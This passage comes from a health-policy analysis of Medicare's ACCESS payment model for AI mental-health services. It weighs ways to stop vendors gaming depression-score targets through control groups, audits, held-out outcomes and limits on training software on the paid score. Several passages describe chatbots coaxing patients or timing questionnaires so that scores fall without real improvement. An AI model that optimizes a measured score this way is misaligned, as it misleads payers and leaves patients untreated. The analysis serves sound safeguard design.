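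Luck would affect the payment a lot, though. With one applicant in ten in the control group, the company would have only about 111 people to compare with, and the difference between the two success rates would have a typical error of about 5 points, enough to move the payment by $24,000. A company that had no effect would beat its controls about half the time. If it never had to pay anything back when it did worse, it would earn about $9,600 on average, a third of what it collects now.

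Combining the control groups of 20 such companies would cut the error to about 2 points. But companies recruit different kinds of patients, so the payer would have to adjust for starting scores and other differences, which would bring back some of the problems of matched comparisons. CMS would also have to survey the control group, and its members would wait a year for a service that might have helped them.

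### Replacing the threshold with a sliding payment

Under ACCESS, a company can earn $288 for the point that takes a patient past a target and nothing for the next point. A sliding payment would spread the money over the whole improvement. If 1,000 patients improved by an average of 5 points and CMS divided the withheld $72,000 evenly across those points, each point would earn $14.40. The company would earn as much for helping a patient go from 9 to 8 as for the point that takes another patient past the target.

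A sliding payment stops a company from concentrating on borderline patients, but not from nudging everyone's score down. If friendlier messages lowered all 1,000 scores by a point without improving anyone's mood, the company would earn an extra $14,400. Under the current rule, the same messages would earn it $17,280 if 6% of patients were one point short of success. A sliding payment also makes patients with very high starting scores more attractive, because their scores have further to fall and tend to fall on their own. Paying only for improvement beyond what is typical for each starting score would reduce that problem.

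According to Bonham's *Recognition Rules and Compensation* (2019), minimum and maximum thresholds on a bonus destroy the incentive for anyone far outside them if the measurement system tends to record success that hasn't happened. If the system tends to miss success that has happened, the thresholds don't necessarily have this effect. The PHQ-9 target probably has the first problem, since scores drop through regression to the mean.

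There is also a reasonable argument for a single bonus. *Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2018) models an employer who can buy extra evidence about a worker's effort at a constant price. The cheapest policy is to keep buying until the evidence is clearly good or clearly bad, and then pay one of two wages. In a depression contract, the payer would commission more outside interviews when a company's results are borderline. This works only if the payer controls the measurement, because a vendor that can repeat the test will stop at the first good result.

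### Fixing the patient list at enrolment

Trial researchers normally analyse everyone they randomized, including those who quit, because quitters tend to differ from people who stay. A payer can do the same by counting every patient from the day they enrol.

ACCESS counts dropouts as failures, but not patients who become ineligible. It could also count every missing baseline as a failure, which would be simple and fair because the company has 60 days to get one. Patients who become too ill for the program are harder to handle, because counting them as failures could give the company a reason to delay their transfer.

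A reasonable compromise would be to publish three figures for each company: successes, failures and patients transferred for medical reasons. An outside clinician could check a sample of the transfers. The transfers wouldn't affect payment, but a company that transferred 8% of its depressed patients when others transferred 2% would have to explain why.

### Outcomes that nobody pays for

A held-out measure is an outcome that the payer tracks without paying for it. If depression scores fall and people also function better, go into hospital less and harm themselves less, the improvement is probably real. If only the paid score improves, the payer should investigate. The PHQ-9 was a held-out measure in Washington State's clinics.

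Medicare can track hospital admissions at very little cost because it already has the claims, which vendors can't edit. Measuring daily functioning requires a questionnaire. ACCESS has an optional one, the 12-question WHODAS 2.0, which covers thinking, mobility, self-care, getting along with people, everyday activities and taking part in society.

Self-harm is the most important outcome, but it is too rare to judge one company by. If 1 in 200 patients needed hospital treatment for self-harm each year (an invented rate), a company with 1,000 patients would expect five cases, and chance alone could produce anything from one to ten. To detect even a doubling of the rate, a payer would have to combine data from several companies or years, so it also needs to review individual cases.

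CMS hopes eventually to pay for improved functioning as well as lower symptom scores. This broader target would be harder to reach by coaxing. But once functioning affects payment, it can no longer serve as an independent check, and CMS would need another one.

### Audits that cost more than cheating earns

An audit deters cheating only if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

If CMS checked 2% of patient records and always spotted a false one, the penalty for inventing a $288 success would have to exceed $14,400 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If a company only had to repay the $288, it would keep the money 98% of the time and lose nothing when caught. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim owes three times the government's loss plus a fine that now exceeds $14,000 per claim. CMS can also expel the company.

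In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken tested audits on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by 8 percentage points. Some losses remained, and relatives of village officials got more of the project jobs, so some of the corruption seems to have shifted to favoritism in hiring.

Audits work best against fabrication, which leaves evidence. Having a chatbot send a questionnaire after a patient's good fortnight breaks no rule, and a huge fine for it would be hard to defend. CMS could still look for the pattern by comparing a company's final scores with its unpaid quarterly ones. If the final scores are consistently two or three points better, and patients get worse again afterwards, the company may be choosing when to measure, which would be a good reason to send in outside interviewers.

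Some payers can also use their own judgement. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1993) that objective and subjective measures can reinforce each other. A more accurate objective measure can make an ongoing relationship more valuable, which gives an employer less reason to break an informal promise to reward good work that the formula misses. A private employer can use both kinds of measure when it decides whether to renew a vendor's contract. Medicare has less freedom to use judgement because it has to treat companies alike under published rules.

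### Changing the measures

If a measure stays the same for ten years, a vendor has more time to tune its product to it. CMS can update the measures and targets in ACCESS, as Washington did with its targets.

Frequent changes make results hard to compare from year to year. They also worry investors, one of whom told PHTI that "capital flees uncertainty" and welcomed ACCESS's ten-year term. And if good results lead to a harder target, a company has a reason to hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, found that stronger ratchet effects can justify larger bonuses. More distortion can also justify them in some circumstances, although the simple one-period model implies the opposite.

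Another possibility is to publish a list of measures in advance and, after the year ends, randomly draw the one that determines payment. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018) show in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* that this kind of uncertainty can lead people to spread their effort more evenly. Investors would know the rules for the whole ten years, and a vendor that wanted to be safe would have to improve everything on the list. Every measure on the list would need to be worth improving, and patients would have more forms to fill in.

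### Rules for the software

A payer could also require vendors to disclose what their software optimizes. The disclosure would cover the reward used in training, the metric used to judge each product experiment, any numerical goals in an AI agent's instructions, and the figures managers use to rank patients or staff.

The ACCESS application form, in CMS's request for applications, gives companies up to 1,000 characters to describe how they use technology and list any FDA-regulated devices, including AI ones. It has no question about what the software learns or which measure the company uses to choose between two versions of it. If CMS added these questions, vendors could file commercially sensitive answers confidentially. Vague answers would be a bigger problem, since almost any company could truthfully claim to optimize "patient wellbeing". A log of every experiment, with its measures and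 the version that won, would be much more useful.

A stricter rule would forbid vendors to use the scores that determine payment to train the software or choose between versions of it. AI developers follow a similar practice when they keep test questions out of a model's training data, because otherwise a good result may show only that the model has learned those questions. The chatbot could still use a patient's PHQ-9 score to treat that patient, but it couldn't learn which conversations make scores fall.

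A ban on training the software on the paid score would be difficult to verify. A vendor could train on a different mood questionnaire, or on cheerful language in messages, and get much the same effect. Its managers would still know which version had brought in more money. An auditor with access to training records could catch direct use of the score, but not every substitute.

The ban might also block useful learning. Software that learns which exercises help patients recover should get better at treating them, just as Schmidgall and colleagues' model got better at psychiatric interviews.

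A more sensible rule would ban training on the scores that vendors collect for payment but allow training on results from outside interviewers, especially results that cover functioning or are collected several months after treatment. Vendors would have less data and learn more slowly. They would also have to keep old versions of their software so that an investigator could check whether an update had changed only the paid score or also improved other outcomes. The argument for this rule is based on how AI systems behave in experiments, not on a trial of the rule itself.

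### Where ACCESS falls short

| Remedy | What ACCESS has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Fixed wording for questionnaires, automatic blood pressure readings | Companies collect mood scores and choose the day |
| Use of every reading | At least three blood pressure readings | One questionnaire score is enough |
| Control group | One applicant in ten, for the evaluation | No effect on payment |
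| Sliding payment | Company's payment slides between 25% and 50% success | Each patient simply passes or fails |
| Fixed patient list | Dropouts count as failures | Patients who become ineligible don't count |
| Held-out measures | Medicare claims, optional functioning questionnaire | Functioning scores for every patient |
| Audits | Random and targeted checks, repayment, expulsion | Little protection against coaxing |
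| Changing measures | CMS can revise them | Companies know exactly what will count |
| Rules for software | Short description of the technology | Disclosure of what the software optimizes |

The gaps matter most for depression and anxiety, where random outside interviews would probably do the most good for the money, and requiring companies to submit every completed questionnaire would cost almost nothing. Linking payment to the control group would fix the largest error in the formula, but it would require CMS to collect new data and would make companies' income less predictable.

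CMS has time to make these changes. Its success threshold will stay at 50% for all companies until the end of 2027, and the first results will show how many patients reach their targets. CMS also promises to publish its risk-adjustment method for the public directory. It had not explained that method shortly before applications opened, according to JD Supra's *Application Window Opens Soon for CMS ACCESS Model Expanding Technology-Supported Care Options*.

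### Germany's prescribed apps

Germany relies more on evidence that a product works before listing it permanently, and less on each year's results. Since 2020, German doctors have been able to prescribe health apps approved by the federal medicines agency, and public insurers must pay for them. To be listed permanently, an app needs a study showing that it benefits patients compared with not using it. An app with promising but incomplete evidence can be listed provisionally, normally for a year, while the manufacturer finishes its study. The manufacturer sets the price for the first year, then negotiates a new price with the insurers, which has usually been much lower.

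Under the country's Digital Act of 2024, at least 20% of the negotiated price must depend on performance from 2026. This is well below the half that ACCESS withholds. A comparative study provides the main evidence that an app works, so the annual measure has less to prove. (The 20% is a share of the price and isn't comparable with the 20% bonus rate in Baker's model, which is a share of the value of the improvement.)

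The weaknesses are different too. A trial tests one version of an app, and an AI product may change substantially afterwards. Insurers also had to pay the manufacturer's price for provisional apps before anyone knew whether they worked. The Digital Act requires manufacturers to report how long and how often patients use the app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their own health. If the performance payment depends mainly on use and satisfaction, Germany will reward the measures a chatbot can most easily raise without helping patients.

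American employers are moving towards paying for performance without any such approval system. *Employers increasingly tie digital health payments to outcomes, PHTI survey finds* (Gleeson, 2026) reports on a survey of 321 people who buy digital health products for employers, health plans and health systems. Most of the employers and health plans link vendors' pay to clinical and financial results. Few employers have enough patients to form a useful control group, so a trial before purchase may be their best protection.

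### PHTI's principles and the case for paying more freely

PHTI's workshop on payment for clinical AI produced three principles:

1. Payers should pay only when AI demonstrably improves on current care, by achieving better outcomes, lower total costs or wider access. The comparison should be with what would really have happened without the AI.
2. Payment should reflect results instead of time or use, with safeguards such as withheld payments and falling prices.
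3. Prices should start high enough to encourage early adoption, then adjust as costs fall and evidence accumulates.

The first principle supports paying for the difference from a control group, though PHTI doesn't propose this. The second deals with overuse but barely covers gaming of the results. The third conflicts with ACCESS, which began with low prices. PHTI's later roadmap extends its advice to evidence, coverage, payment and delivery, according to *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026).

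Many people in the industry think the greater danger is that useful AI will never reach patients. By September 2025, the FDA had authorized 1,357 devices that use AI, but insurers were paying for very few of them, according to an article in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). CMS (2025) argued that payment had not kept up with technology and that patients were missing out. Bettelheim cites the Bipartisan Policy Center's finding that narrow payment rules have led health systems to favour AI for administration, where the financial return is more reliable.

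ACCESS's low prices could add to the problem. Rock Health's *CMS math* reports that many companies doubted they could sustain a service at those rates. Measurement is also expensive. Barr's *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act* (2026) argues that many practices and health systems lack the data systems they need to succeed when payment depends on results. One federal official quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks* said, "we don't want to build a whole quality industrial complex around reporting."

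For low-risk services, paying early and finding out whether they work may well be better than requiring proof first. If a product would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, making 1,000 depressed patients wait a year for it would mean 150 fewer recoveries. If the product is useless, Medicare would lose at most $144,000 by paying for it for the same patients.

Medicare could weaken the incentive without lowering the price by guaranteeing a company $115 of the $144 per patient and making only $29 depend on results. That would give a good company a more predictable income and reduce the reward for coaxing. But it would also let a company that does nothing collect $115 instead of $72. The change therefore makes sense only if the company has shown in a trial that its product works, or if CMS can quickly remove companies whose patients do no better than the control group.

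Better measurement doesn't have to burden small companies either. If Medicare paid for the outside interviews, a company with 100 patients wouldn't need a new data system, and CMS could combine the results of several small companies. PHTI's *Clinical AI* recommends that evidence requirements increase with clinical risk, which seems right. A walking coach could start with little more than a fixed fee and a check of hospital claims. A chatbot that treats severe depression needs to start with outside interviews and a review of every serious incident, because misjudging a patient can cause serious harm.

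Ateev Mehrotra, a health policy researcher at Brown University, questions whether payers should look for ways to pay for each AI product at all, and would rather ask how AI can help clinicians care for more patients at high quality and lower cost. Under that approach, a clinic would buy the software out of its ordinary income, and the vendor would have no questionnaire target of its own. The clinic would still respond to whatever its payers measure, but its clinicians would also see the patients in person.
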